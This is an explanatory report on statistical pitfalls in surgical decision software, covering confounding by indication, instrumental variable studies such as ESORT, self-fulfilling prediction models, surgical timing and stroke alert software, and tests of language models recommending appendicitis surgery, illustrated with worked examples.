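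The 30% is a risk prediction, an estimate of what will happen to a patient under the care such patients usually receive. The surgeon needs the treatment effect, the difference between the patient's outcome with the operation and without it. For the man with the perforated bowel, the operation lowers his chance of dying by 60 percentage points.

POTTER and MySurgeryRisk can't estimate how a patient would do without surgery, because every patient in their training data had an operation. In the new MySurgeryRisk, the type of operation contributed more to the predictions than anything else, so somebody has to propose an operation before the model can assess it. Surgeons had also judged the training patients fit enough for surgery. The calculators may well underestimate the risk for someone most surgeons would turn away, because the training data include few comparable patients.

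Surgeons do not choose patients at random, so building a second calculator from patients who did not have surgery and subtracting one risk from the other can make a helpful operation look harmful, or a harmful one look helpful.

### Confounding by indication

In a hypothetical example, a disease has 100 severe and 100 mild cases. Surgeons operate on 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. The table shows how many patients die.

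| | Had surgery | Deaths | No surgery | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 0.6 (3%) | 80 | 1.6 (2%) |
| Total | 100 | 16.6 (16.6%) | 100 | 9.6 (9.6%) |

Surgery halves the death rate among severe cases and raises it only slightly among mild ones. Yet the totals in the bottom row make surgery look dangerous, since 16.6% of patients died with it and 9.6% without. The totals mislead because most of the patients who had surgery were already severely ill. This distortion, which arises because the patients chosen for surgery differ from those not chosen, is called confounding by indication.

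If a program learned from the totals and made this mistake, advising against every operation, 42 of the 200 patients would die. About 26 die under the surgeons' existing choices. The best policy, operating on all the severe cases and none of the mild ones, would result in 22 deaths.

If the records include how severe each case was, statisticians can compare patients who had surgery with equally ill patients who didn't. Regression does this for many characteristics at once, estimating the effect of surgery while holding the recorded characteristics constant. Propensity scoring compares patients who had the same estimated chance of being chosen for surgery. But a surgeon may operate because the patient looks grey and lies very still, and if nobody recorded that, neither method can correct for it. Adding more patients doesn't help, because the same fact is missing for all of them.

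### Using differences between hospitals

A randomised trial avoids the problem by leaving the choice to chance. Where no adequate trial exists, researchers can look for an instrumental variable, something in ordinary practice that works a little like a coin toss. It has to change who gets surgery without otherwise affecting how patients do.

Differences in how readily hospitals operate may serve as one, because emergency patients seldom choose a hospital for that reason. Hutchings, O'Neill and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of emergency surgery for five common acute conditions*, used these differences in the ESORT study (Emergency Surgery or Not). They had records of nearly 890,000 emergency admissions to 175 English hospitals between 2010 and 2019, for appendicitis, gallstone disease, diverticular disease, abdominal wall hernia and intestinal obstruction. The alternatives to emergency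 surgery included antibiotics, drainage through the skin and a planned operation later. The method has four steps.

1. Measure the instrument. For each patient, the team calculated the share of similar emergency patients who had received emergency surgery at the same hospital in the previous 12 months. They called this the hospital's tendency to operate.
2. Check that it predicts treatment. A statistic called F measures how strongly it does so, and researchers usually want a value above 10. Here it ran from 141 for appendicitis to 9,053 for gallstone disease.
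3. Check that the patients are alike. Hospitals with high and low tendencies had patients of similar age, frailty and general health, which makes it more believable that they were also alike in ways nobody recorded.
4. Compare outcomes between the hospitals and attribute the difference to the extra operations.

The last step is easier to follow with illustrative numbers. Hospital A operates on 60 of every 100 patients and hospital B on 40 of every 100. The patients are otherwise the same, and those at A spend an average of one more day at home. Per 100 patients, 20 extra operations have produced 100 extra days, so each of those operations was worth five days:

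effect of surgery = difference in average outcome / difference in operation rate = 1 / 0.20 = 5 days

The comparison isn't between patients who had surgery and patients who didn't, so the surgeons' reasons for choosing between them don't affect it. Hutchings and colleagues used the same kind of comparison in a more elaborate calculation that lets the effect of surgery vary from patient to patient.

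The result depends on four assumptions, which *Local Instrumental Variable Methods to Address Confounding and Heterogeneity*, a companion paper from the same project, sets out. Only the first, that the instrument predicts treatment, can be tested. The second is that a hospital's tendency to operate is unrelated to unrecorded differences between patients. This would fail if hospitals that tend to operate more were in districts where people arrive sicker.

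The third assumption is that a hospital's tendency to operate affects patients' outcomes only through surgery itself. A hospital that operates often might also have better nursing, which would help its patients whether or not they had an operation. The ESORT researchers adjusted for each hospital's past death and readmission rates to reduce this risk, but they could not rule it out. The fourth assumption is that a hospital with a higher tendency to operate is at least as likely to operate on every kind of patient as a hospital with a lower one. This could fail if, for instance, a hospital operated on nearly all its fit patients but on fewer frail patients than other hospitals did. The researchers found that surgery became steadily more common as the hospital's tendency rose, which supports the assumption on average but can't confirm it for each patient.

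### What ESORT found

The main outcome was the number of days a patient was alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after admission. Anyone who died in that time scored zero. The table shows the estimated difference that emergency surgery made. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Condition | Share who had emergency surgery | All patients, days | Patients without frailty, days | Patients with severe frailty, days |
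|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 92.3% | −0.7 (−2.1 to 0.6) | −0.2 (−1.6 to 1.2) | −21.0 (−27.4 to −14.6) |
| Gallstone disease | 21.6% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.4) | −5.7 (−11.3 to −0.2) |
| Diverticular disease | 11.4% | −2.7 (−15.7 to 10.4) | 5.4 (−2.6 to 13.3) | −38.9 (−63.3 to −14.6) |
| Abdominal wall hernia | 58.8% | −0.1 (−2.4 to 2.3) | 2.3 (0.4 to 4.2) | −19.5 (−26.6 to −12.3) |
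| Intestinal obstruction | 30.5% | 3.3 (−3.1 to 9.8) | 18.2 (14.8 to 22.5) | −34.5 (−46.7 to −22.4) |

For intestinal obstruction, the average effect of emergency surgery is almost useless as a guide because the effect varies so much with frailty. Across all patients there was no clear difference, with an estimated gain of 3.3 days and an interval from about three days lost to ten gained. But patients without frailty gained 18.2 days from emergency surgery, while patients with severe frailty lost 34.5. A hospital that concluded from the average that the choice doesn't matter would be making a serious mistake with both groups.

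Simple comparisons of the same patients would have misled in both directions. Among patients with diverticular disease, 9.3% of those who had emergency surgery died within 90 days, compared with 3.0% of those who did not, so surgery looked dangerous. Among patients with intestinal obstruction, surgery looked protective, with death rates of 7.6% with it and 13.4% without it. The instrumental variable analysis showed no clear difference in deaths for either condition, but the intervals were wide enough that surgery could still have a benefit or harm of several percentage points.

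Some of the subgroup results are hard to believe. In intestinal obstruction, patients with three or more other illnesses gained 26 days from emergency surgery, yet patients with severe frailty, many of whom must have had several illnesses, lost 34.5 days. Patients aged 80 to 84 lost about 25 days, while those aged 85 and over lost fewer than 9. These inconsistencies probably arise because estimates from small subgroups are unstable. The harm to severely frail patients is more convincing because it appeared in all five conditions.

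Hutchings and colleagues also had no scan results, so they couldn't distinguish, for example, a blocked bowel that was losing its blood supply from one that might clear by itself. A surgeon would operate on the first at once, however frail the patient, unless the patient preferred otherwise. The table can support general caution about frailty, but it doesn't justify a program that refuses surgery because of frailty alone.

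### Estimates for individual patients

Software that advises on a particular patient would ideally use an estimate for that patient. The companion ESORT paper derives one using local instrumental variables, a method that starts with each patient's propensity for surgery. This is the probability of having the operation, given the patient's recorded characteristics and the hospital's tendency to operate.

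Everything that counts against surgery but isn't in the record then goes into a single number, which can be called resistance. It runs from 0 to 1, and a patient has surgery if their propensity is greater than their resistance. Among patients with a propensity of 0.70, the 70% with the lowest resistance have surgery.

Now compare them with the same kind of patients at a slightly keener hospital, where the propensity is 0.71. The only people whose treatment differs are those with a resistance between 0.70 and 0.71. Any difference in the average outcome must come from them, so it reveals the effect of surgery on patients at that margin:

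effect at the margin = change in average outcome / change in propensity

Repeating this across many hospitals and propensities gives the effect at each level of resistance. The final step estimates the effect for an individual patient, using whether that patient had surgery. A patient with a propensity of 0.70 who had surgery must have had a resistance below 0.70, so the estimate is the average effect over the range from 0 to 0.70. For a patient with the same propensity who did not have surgery, it is the average from 0.70 to 1.

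Suppose that surgery gains 10 days for patients with a resistance of 0 and loses 10 days for those with a resistance of 1, and that the effect changes linearly in between. Two patients have identical records and a propensity of 0.70. The estimated effect is 3 days gained for the one who had surgery and 7 days lost for the one who didn't. The estimates differ only because the surgeon's decision reflected information missing from the record.

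This limits the method's use in a machine that has to advise before the surgeon decides. Until then, nobody can tell where in the range a new patient falls, so the best estimate for both of these patients is the average over the whole range, which is zero. Person-level estimates of this kind are useful for studying past decisions and finding groups who benefit, but they can't replace the surgeon's judgement because they depend on it.

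They are also uncertain. For diverticular disease, the estimated effect of emergency surgery depended on the method. *Local Instrumental Variable Methods to Address Confounding and Heterogeneity* measures benefit over one year in quality-adjusted life years, where a year of full health counts as one. In days of full health, ordinary regression estimated a loss of about 22 days, and a more traditional instrumental variable method estimated a loss of about 27. The local method estimated a gain of 17 days, with an interval from a loss of 30 to a gain of 65. That interval is for the average of all 138,869 patients, and the estimate for any one patient must be even less certain.

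The calculation also depends on the researchers choosing the right mathematical form for the link between propensity and outcome. The hospital records did not include quality of life, so the researchers took those values from other published studies. Emergency surgery was estimated to be cost-effective for 46.9% of severely frail patients with diverticular disease, although the main ESORT analysis found that this group lost nearly 39 days on average. The two analyses measure different things over different periods, but a surgeon who received both results for the same patient would have good reason to be puzzled.

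### When two methods give different answers

An acute subdural haematoma is a collection of blood between the brain and the skull, usually after a blow to the head. A neurosurgeon can open the skull and remove the blood at once, or watch the patient closely and operate only if necessary. Van Essen, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Acute Surgery vs Conservative Treatment for Traumatic Acute Subdural Hematoma*, followed 711 patients at 18 American trauma centres. The share of patients who had early surgery ranged from 0% to 86% across centres, with a median of 17%.

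The patients who had early surgery were much sicker than those who did not. On the standard coma scale, where 15 is fully awake and 3 is the lowest score, they averaged 6.8 on arrival, compared with 11.4 for the others. Neither pupil reacted to light in 32% of the early surgery patients, compared with 9% of the others. Van Essen and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences using regression and propensity scores, and both analyses suggested worse recovery after surgery.

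They then compared centres by how much they favoured early surgery, after allowing for differences in their patients, and the apparent harm disappeared. Compared with patients at a centre with a low rate of early surgery, those at a centre with a rate 22 percentage points higher had 1.05 times the odds of a better recovery at six months (interval 0.88 to 1.26). The centres had similar patients on the available measures. A standard formula put the typical risk of a poor recovery between 35% and 39% in all four groups of centres, from the least to the most inclined to operate.

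Van Essen and colleagues attribute the apparent harm to confounding that the adjustments missed. That is the most likely explanation, although the two approaches gave similar results in a larger European study of the same question. Six-month outcomes were also missing for 194 of the 711 patients, and the researchers had to compensate for this statistically.

Van Essen and colleagues' result suggests that a centre whose policy shifted somewhat towards early surgery would not, on average, see better recoveries. Early surgery could still make a difference to a given patient, and they are clear that a patient who is deteriorating quickly under the pressure of a large haematoma needs an operation. The evidence comes from patients whom one centre would operate on and another would not.

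The bias can also make surgery look better than it is. Floyd, Thigpen and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Surgical Treatment With Adverse Events and Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 72,823 older Americans who broke the upper arm near the shoulder in 2011. Surgeons operated on 16.3% of them and tended to choose younger, fitter patients. After ordinary adjustment, surgery appeared to lower the risk of death over the following year by about one percentage point. When the researchers compared areas with high and low surgery rates, surgery appeared to raise the risk, with about nine additional deaths for every 100 additional operations.

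Fitter patients explain part of this contrast, but the two figures also describe different people. Ordinary adjustment estimates the effect on everyone who had surgery, including those who clearly needed it, while comparing areas estimates the effect on borderline patients, who would have surgery in one area and a sling in another. Surgery could help the first group and harm the second. Floyd and colleagues also lacked data on how complex the fractures were. If the worst fractures were more common in areas with high surgery rates, that would account for some of the deaths.

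A software recommendation matters most for borderline patients, because it is unlikely to change what happens to anyone else. A program trained on the adjusted shoulder data would recommend more surgery, and the patients who had the extra operations would be those for whom the other analysis found harm.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

When doctors use a prediction to decide on treatment, they change the outcomes it was meant to predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm patients and look more accurate as a result.

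In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will be alive in six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have poor prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone had radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived six months. The model learned these rates, and its AUC was 0.65. Radiotherapy made no difference to the slow group, so 70 still survive under the new policy. In the fast group, only 20 survive without radiotherapy. The model's AUC rises to 0.75 because the patients it predicted would do badly now do even worse, with 20 more deaths.

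A hospital that monitored only the AUC would count this as a success. Checking calibration would reveal a problem, since the model predicted 40% survival in the fast group and only 20% survived. But a well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it, the outcomes in each group can't have changed.

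But a helpful model can appear to get worse. Suppose software identifies patients at high risk of a burst appendix, surgeons operate on them early, and few of the appendixes burst. The predictions look wrong because people acted on them. Routine monitoring might lead the hospital to withdraw the software, or to retrain it on the new data, in which the high-risk patients appear to be at low risk.

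The proofs cover a situation simpler than real surgical practice, with one treatment, two kinds of patient and an earlier policy of treating either everybody or nobody. Even so, van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that harmful self-fulfilling predictions arose with ordinary treatment effects, and sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Whether a change in the AUC is good or bad depends on what doctors did before and which patients they now treat.

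Harm from a surgical risk calculator could be even harder to detect. If surgeons stopped operating on patients whom POTTER rated as very likely to die, those patients would not appear in the surgical database, which contains only people who had operations. Deaths after surgery would fall. The hospital could check the calculator against its records every month and find nothing wrong, unless it also followed the patients it had turned away.

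## Choosing the moment to operate

The ESORT researchers compared emergency surgery with everything else, including an operation some weeks later. A patient's surgeon has a narrower choice, every day or every few hours, between operating now and waiting to look again. Waiting is worthwhile as long as its expected gain exceeds its expected loss.

### One more day with a blocked bowel

Suppose a patient has a blocked small bowel. Some blockages clear by themselves if staff rest the bowel and drain the stomach. But a blocked loop can also strangulate, which means that it loses its blood supply and starts to die. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, with harm counted in days of illness. If the blockage clears, the patient avoids an operation and saves 5 days. If the bowel strangulates while the surgeon waits, the patient loses 20 days compared with having had surgery in time. The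 surgeon should wait another day if

chance of recovery × 5 > chance of strangulation × 20

| | Day one | Day two | Day three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery in the next day | 30% | 18% | 8% |
| Expected gain from waiting, days | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chance of strangulation in the next day | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Expected loss from waiting, days | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Better choice | Wait | Operate, narrowly | Operate |

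On day one, waiting scores better than operating, 1.5 to 0.8. By day three, most of the blockages that were going to clear have cleared, and operating scores better, 1.2 to 0.4.

Small errors in the estimated probabilities can reverse the decision. If the chance of strangulation on day two is 4%, the expected loss falls to 0.8 days and the surgeon should wait. A hospital would need records of about 6,600 similar patients at the same stage of the illness to estimate a risk of that size to within half a percentage point. The day-one decision is also sensitive to such errors, since the expected gain and loss are both 1.0 days if the chance of recovery is 20% and the chance of strangulation is 5%.

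The answer also depends on how many days the patient would lose to surgery. For someone frail, who would lose 15 days instead of 5, day three becomes a tie if the other numbers stay the same.

Comparing one day at a time leaves out what the surgeon might learn by waiting. Suppose that on day two the patient has swallowed a dye, and an X-ray the next morning will show how far it has travelled. By then 77% of such patients will still have a blockage that has neither cleared nor strangulated. If the X-ray indicates good prospects for half of them, and further waiting is worth one day to each of those, using the result adds about 0.4 days to the value of waiting (0.77 × 0.5 × 1). That exceeds the earlier 0.1-day advantage of operating, so the surgeon should wait for the X-ray. To account for this, a program has to start from the last day on which it would consider waiting and work backwards,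 because the value of waiting today depends on how good tomorrow's decision will be.

### What timing software has to do

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Next‐Generation Surgery*, mention a neural network that predicts whether a trauma patient will need specialised surgery within 12 hours of reaching hospital. A program could make that prediction once, on arrival, but to help with a recurring decision it has to revise its estimates as the patient's condition changes.

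Suppose a blood test is abnormal in 60% of patients whose bowel will strangulate in the next day and in 15% of the others (illustrative figures again). On day one, an abnormal result raises the chance of strangulation from 4% to about 14%. The expected loss from waiting rises from 0.8 to 2.9 days, and the surgeon should operate even if the chance of recovery is still 30%.

Hospital staff take measurements at irregular intervals. A nurse worried about a patient takes blood pressure every fifteen minutes, while a patient who seems well may go all night without a reading. Software has to allow for the age of each result, since a normal blood test from yesterday morning is weak evidence about this evening. It can also learn from the gaps between measurements, because frequent testing usually means somebody is concerned. This improves predictions, but only while staff keep their habits. If the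 hospital started testing everybody every six hours, the gaps would no longer reflect the nurses' concern.

The most awkward problem is that surgery often ends the wait. When a surgeon operates on day two, nobody finds out whether the blockage would have cleared on day three. Statisticians call such a record censored. Standard methods can handle censoring that is unrelated to the patient's prospects, but here the two are related because surgeons operate on the patients who worry them.

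Suppose that 10 of 100 hypothetical patients will develop strangulation tomorrow if nobody operates. Surgeons examine all 100 and operate on 20, including 7 of the 10. Of the 80 left waiting, 3 develop strangulation, or just under 4%. A program trained on these records would estimate the risk of waiting a day at about 4%. That is correct for patients whom a surgeon has examined and decided not to operate on yet, but the risk for patients nobody has examined is 10%. At 10%, the expected loss on day one is 2.0 days, and operating is the better choice for the average patient. The program could therefore be reliable as a second opinion after a surgeon's examination but dangerous if it replaced that examination.

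### Learning when to act from old records

Reinforcement learning is a group of methods for learning a sequence of decisions. The developer defines the patient's state (the latest results and how long the illness has lasted), the possible actions (wait or operate) and a reward, such as days alive and at home. From many past hospital stays, the program estimates the value of each action in each state. For waiting, the calculation is:

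value of waiting = reward today + expected value of the best action tomorrow

This is the backward reasoning from the X-ray example, repeated until the estimates settle. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The sepsis program that Loftus and colleagues described learned its drug and fluid doses this way.

A program that learns from hospital records can't test a policy by trying it, as a chess program can by playing another game, so its developers judge the policy using past patients who happened to get the treatment it recommends. If a stay involves 20 decisions and surgeons agree with the policy 80% of the time at each one, only about 12 patients in 1,000 will have received the recommended treatment from start to finish. Statisticians can give those 12 extra weight to stand in for the rest, but one death among them could then change the result. The comparison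 is also open to confounding by indication, as it was with the sepsis program.

The policy may also recommend something that surgeons almost never did, such as waiting a fourth day while the blood tests get worse. The records contain hardly any such patients, so the estimated value of waiting that long is close to a guess. Because the policy always chooses the action with the highest estimate, it will tend to favour actions whose value has been overestimated.

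To learn whether the software's recommendations are better than the surgeons' decisions, a hospital has to let the software influence the care of some patients and compare their outcomes with those of other patients. If the hospital ran the software with its output hidden from staff, it could count how often the software and the surgeons disagreed, but it could not tell which choice was better because only the surgeons' choices would have been carried out.

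### Early or delayed surgery for pancreatitis

In severe pancreatitis, part of the pancreas or the tissue around it can die and become infected. Guidelines advise doctors to wait at least four weeks from the start of the illness before draining or removing the dead tissue, so that a wall has time to form around it. Some patients die before then, and specialists disagree about whether to wait. In an international survey, 55% would have postponed the intervention and 45% would have gone ahead as soon as they diagnosed infection.

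Lan, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Classification of Infected Necrotizing Pancreatitis for Surgery Within or Beyond 4 Weeks*, cite that survey as a reason to want advice for individual patients. They trained three kinds of model to choose between surgery before four weeks and later surgery, using the records of 223 people who had surgery at one Chinese hospital between 2009 and 2012. Logistic regression was right 71% of the time, a support vector machine 78% and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 80%. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in the clinical application of machine learning in acute pancreatitis*, conclude from these results that machine learning can effectively predict the best time for surgery.

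That conclusion depends on Lan and colleagues' assumption that the best time for surgery was whenever a successful operation had taken place. They left out the 37 patients who died. Of the 186 survivors, 113 had delayed surgery, so always predicting delayed surgery would have counted as correct about 61% of the time. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing, or about 37 survivors, so each one changed the measured accuracy by nearly three percentage points. Adding simulated patients to the data raised the best accuracy to 89%, but these were modelled on the real patients, so they added no new information about when surgery works best.

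Leaving out the deaths also removed most of the evidence that early surgery might be a mistake. Of the 106 patients who had early surgery, 33 died, compared with 4 of the 117 who had it later. The hospital's surgeons operated early on patients who kept deteriorating, so the models largely learned to reproduce that practice. Like POTTER, the models had no data on patients who did not have surgery.

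Two of the three models also relied on an organ failure score measured before the operation. A doctor deciding in week two whether to wait can't know what the patient's score will be just before an operation in week six.

Luo, Lan and colleagues (2020) used a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the patient and updates it with each new laboratory result. One version also accounts for the time between results. They trained it on 15,813 patients with pancreatitis at a hospital in China and tested it on an American database. López Gordo, Ramirez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Machine Learning for Precision Medicine in Acute Pancreatitis*, give its AUC as 0.70, but the original paper reports values above 0.70 for this type of network, including 0.75 for the time-aware version and 0.76 for a closely related network. Updating the prediction as results arrive suits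 the problem better than predicting once, and testing the network on data from another country is a strength. But it predicts when surgeons operated, which may not have been the right time.

Some newer work still confuses having an operation with needing one. *Inflammation, Organ Failure, and the Path to Surgery in Acute Pancreatitis*, from February 2026, examines which patients had an operation and calls an early rise in interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation, a predictor of "surgical necessity", but such a finding shows only what surgeons respond to.

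Evidence on when to operate conflicts. *Association between Timing of Surgical Intervention and Mortality in 15,813 Acute Pancreatitis* found that patients who had surgery earlier were more likely to die. Surgeons may have operated sooner on sicker patients, which could explain much of this, and patients who had surgery in week six must have survived the first five weeks. The randomised POINTER trial assigned patients with infected dead tissue to immediate or postponed treatment. According to *Direct Endoscopic Necrosectomy*, the two groups did not differ in deaths, new organ failure, major complications or time in hospital. Both groups received stepwise treatment that began with less invasive methods, so the trial doesn't show that early open surgery is safe. But it suggests that a program trained on the hospital records could overestimate the risk of early treatment.

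### Finding blocked arteries in stroke

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, a suitable patient has almost nothing to gain from waiting, because the chance of a good recovery falls as time passes. In a procedure called thrombectomy, a specialist passes a thin tube through the blood vessels, often from the groin, and removes the clot. Software that checks the brain scan for a blocked artery is meant to help doctors start sooner on the treatment they would have given anyway. It doesn't compare the benefits of waiting with those of operating.

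The best evidence comes from *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Four Houston-area hospitals switched on the software about six weeks apart, in random order except that the academic hospital went last because it had more trainees to prepare. Before a hospital's start date, the software received its scans but sent no alerts. Afterwards, when the software detected a blockage, it alerted the whole stroke team by phone, usually within five minutes of the scan. Team members could view the images and message each other in the same app.

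The staggered start matters because hospitals are always trying to treat strokes faster, so improvements that were coming anyway would look like effects of the software in a simple before-and-after comparison. Among the 243 patients in the trial, the time from reaching hospital to starting thrombectomy fell by 11.2 minutes after adjustment (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a typical time of about 100 minutes. Most of the time saved was after the scan. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that the shared app helped different teams prepare at the same time, and that people may have worked faster because colleagues could see what they were doing. The trial can't separate these effects from the effect of the software's clot detection.

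It is much less clear that patients did better. After 90 days, 42% of those treated with the software switched on could live independently, compared with 32% of the others. But the adjusted odds ratio of 1.3 had a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, more than saving 11 minutes could plausibly achieve. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation, although the later patients had slightly less damage on their first scans and somewhat fewer blockages in the main artery of the neck. Everyone in the analysis had a thrombectomy, so the trial also can't show whether the software found patients whom doctors would have missed.

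A much larger English study did measure how many patients had the procedure. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, 2025) covers 452,952 stroke patients at all 107 hospitals that admit them, 26 of which took part in an evaluation of software called Brainomix 360 Stroke. At those 26, the share of patients who had thrombectomy doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%. But the share also rose at hospitals without the software, from 1.6% to 2.6%, according to *NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients* (Wilkinson, 2025). At the same relative rate of increase, the 26 hospitals would have reached about 3.7%. If they would have improved at that rate without the software, it accounts for at most about 0.9 percentage points of their rise.

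NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that patients at smaller stroke units left for a specialist centre 64 minutes sooner when doctors used the software. They were also more likely to be functioning well when they went home. This is the most encouraging result on outcomes, but use of the software was not randomised. Doctors used it for 15,377 of the 71,017 patients in that part of the analysis, and may have used it more often for patients who already looked like good candidates for treatment.

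Two studies from the summer of 2026 compared patients treated before and after their hospitals introduced such software. In *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, which followed 970 thrombectomy patients in western Sweden, the typical time from scan to procedure fell from 47 minutes to 35. *CATalyze-AI* followed 265 patients at two hospitals that send people elsewhere for thrombectomy. Its main measure, the time from arrival to the transfer request, did not clearly change, but the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by about 31 minutes. Most of that reduction must have come after the request, when doctors had already made the decision the software was meant to speed up. Better transport or a faster team at the receiving hospital could explain it as well as the software could.

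*A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)*, a review from April 2026, concludes that this kind of software has been shown to save time but not yet to preserve patients' function. That is a fair reading of the randomised evidence. A trial would need far more than 243 patients to detect the benefit of an 11-minute saving, and hospitals in England could no longer easily provide a comparison group because every stroke centre there has had such software since 2024.

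### Patients whose referral is overdue

Sometimes surgery is delayed without anyone having decided to wait. A patient visits the same clinic every few months, the treatment changes a little each time, and no one asks whether a surgeon should be involved. Software can search the records for such patients and prompt the doctor to consider a referral.

In epilepsy, for example, surgery can stop seizures in some patients when drugs have failed, yet referral often takes years. Most of the evidence that an operation might help is in the clinic notes, in remarks that seizures are continuing or that a doctor has added a third drug. A program can learn which words and phrases are typical in the notes of patients who later had surgery, and use them to score other patients' notes.

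*Automated, machine learning-based alerts increase epilepsy surgery referrals* (Wissel et al., 2023) reports a randomised trial at American children's neurology clinics. Software screened 4,858 children before their appointments to identify possible candidates for surgery. For those it identified, chance determined whether the doctor received an alert. Doctors referred 9.8% of the 204 children in the alert group for a surgical assessment, compared with 3.1% of the 96 others. Nine children in the alert group had surgery and none in the other group did. The numbers are small (20 referrals against 3), and the confidence interval for the difference just includes no effect. A program that learns from past surgical patients may also overlook the kinds of children whom doctors have seldom referred.

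A simple rule may be enough for severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. An ultrasound scan measures the valve, but the doctor who ordered it may not act on the result. In *Electronic Provider Notification to Facilitate the Recognition and Management of Severe Aortic Stenosis*, Tanguturi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 285 clinicians either to receive an electronic message when a patient's scan suggested severe narrowing or to continue as usual. Within a year, 48.2% of patients in the message group had a new valve, compared with 37.2% of the others.

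An increase of 11 percentage points is large for a message, and it required no machine learning. Even so, about half the patients whose doctors received the message had no new valve a year later. Some of them probably should have had one. Others may have had no symptoms, been too frail or preferred to avoid the procedure, and a system that booked an operation for everyone with a narrow valve would have booked one for them too.

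## Language models asked whether to operate

The programs described so far each do one job that their developers chose in advance. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, has learned to produce text from an enormous amount of existing text. It can answer many kinds of questions in ordinary words, including whether a patient should have an operation.

In most tests, researchers take patients whose treatment doctors have already decided and write a summary of each case that includes the age, symptoms, blood results and scan reports but not the decision. They give the summary to the model and ask it to choose from a short list of treatments, such as surgery or antibiotics. They count how often its answer matches the surgeons' decision. In cancer care, the comparison is usually with a tumour board, a meeting at which surgeons, cancer doctors and other specialists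 agree on a plan for each patient. The model's answers do not affect anyone's treatment.

AI companies release new models faster than journals publish studies, so most published results concern models that newer ones have replaced.

### Three models and the same 113 patients

*Feasibility of GPT-3.5 versus Machine Learning for Automated Surgical Decision-Making Determination* (2024) describes an early test that is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2023, researchers gave GPT-3.5 the findings of 113 patients who had come to two German hospitals with pain on the right side of the belly. Pathologists had confirmed appendicitis in 63 of them. The model had to choose between keyhole surgery and treatment without an operation, and it agreed with the surgeons in 102 cases (90.3%). In the other 11, the surgeons chose to operate and the model advised against it.

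An agreement rate counts every mismatch equally, even though some do more harm than others. On the illustrative scores used earlier for appendicitis, a missed case is five times as bad as an unnecessary operation, so 11 missed cases would do more harm than 50 unnecessary operations. The researchers also entered all the patients' cases in one chat window, where earlier cases could affect later answers, and pressed the model for a best guess whenever it gave no clear recommendation.

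*From Bedside to Bot-Side* (2025) tested two newer models on the same 113 patients in February and March 2025. DeepSeek R1 agreed with the surgeons in 80.5% of cases and GPT-4.5 in 70.8%. When the researchers added the full text of an international appendicitis guideline, agreement rose to 83.2% and 76.1%. The gains were about three and six patients, and neither was statistically significant. One reason may be that DeepSeek R1 could not read the guideline's flowchart for sorting patients by risk.

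DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.5 scored lower than the older GPT-3.5 on the same patients, but this doesn't show that they were worse, because the researchers changed the method. They gave each newer model all 113 patients in a single spreadsheet and asked for the whole list of recommendations at once. Both models also tended to advise against surgery when the ultrasound was unclear or the blood tests showed little inflammation. The surgeons often operated on such patients anyway, perhaps more often than the guideline warrants, so some of the recommendations counted as errors may have followed the guideline more closely than the surgeons did.

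A random forest, a much simpler program, did about as well in the GPT-3.5 study. After training on 90 of the patients, it agreed with the surgeons on 20 of the remaining 23.

### Agreement beyond chance

When surgeons operate on nearly every patient, a model can agree with them most of the time just by recommending surgery for nearly every patient. The table gives an example with 100 hypothetical patients.

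| | Surgeons operated | Surgeons did not operate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommended surgery | 87 | 9 | 96 |
| Model advised against surgery | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The model agrees with the surgeons on 88 patients, which sounds impressive. But it picked out only one of the ten patients whom the surgeons did not operate on. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this by asking how much agreement would arise by chance, given how often each side chooses surgery. Here both would choose surgery for 0.96 × 0.90, or 86.4% of patients, and both would decide against it for 0.04 × 0.10, or 0.4%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 86.8%, and

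kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) = 0.09

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the surgeons and the model had each chosen surgery for half the patients, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Researchers commonly call values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.81 in the appendicitis study, so chance does not explain its result.

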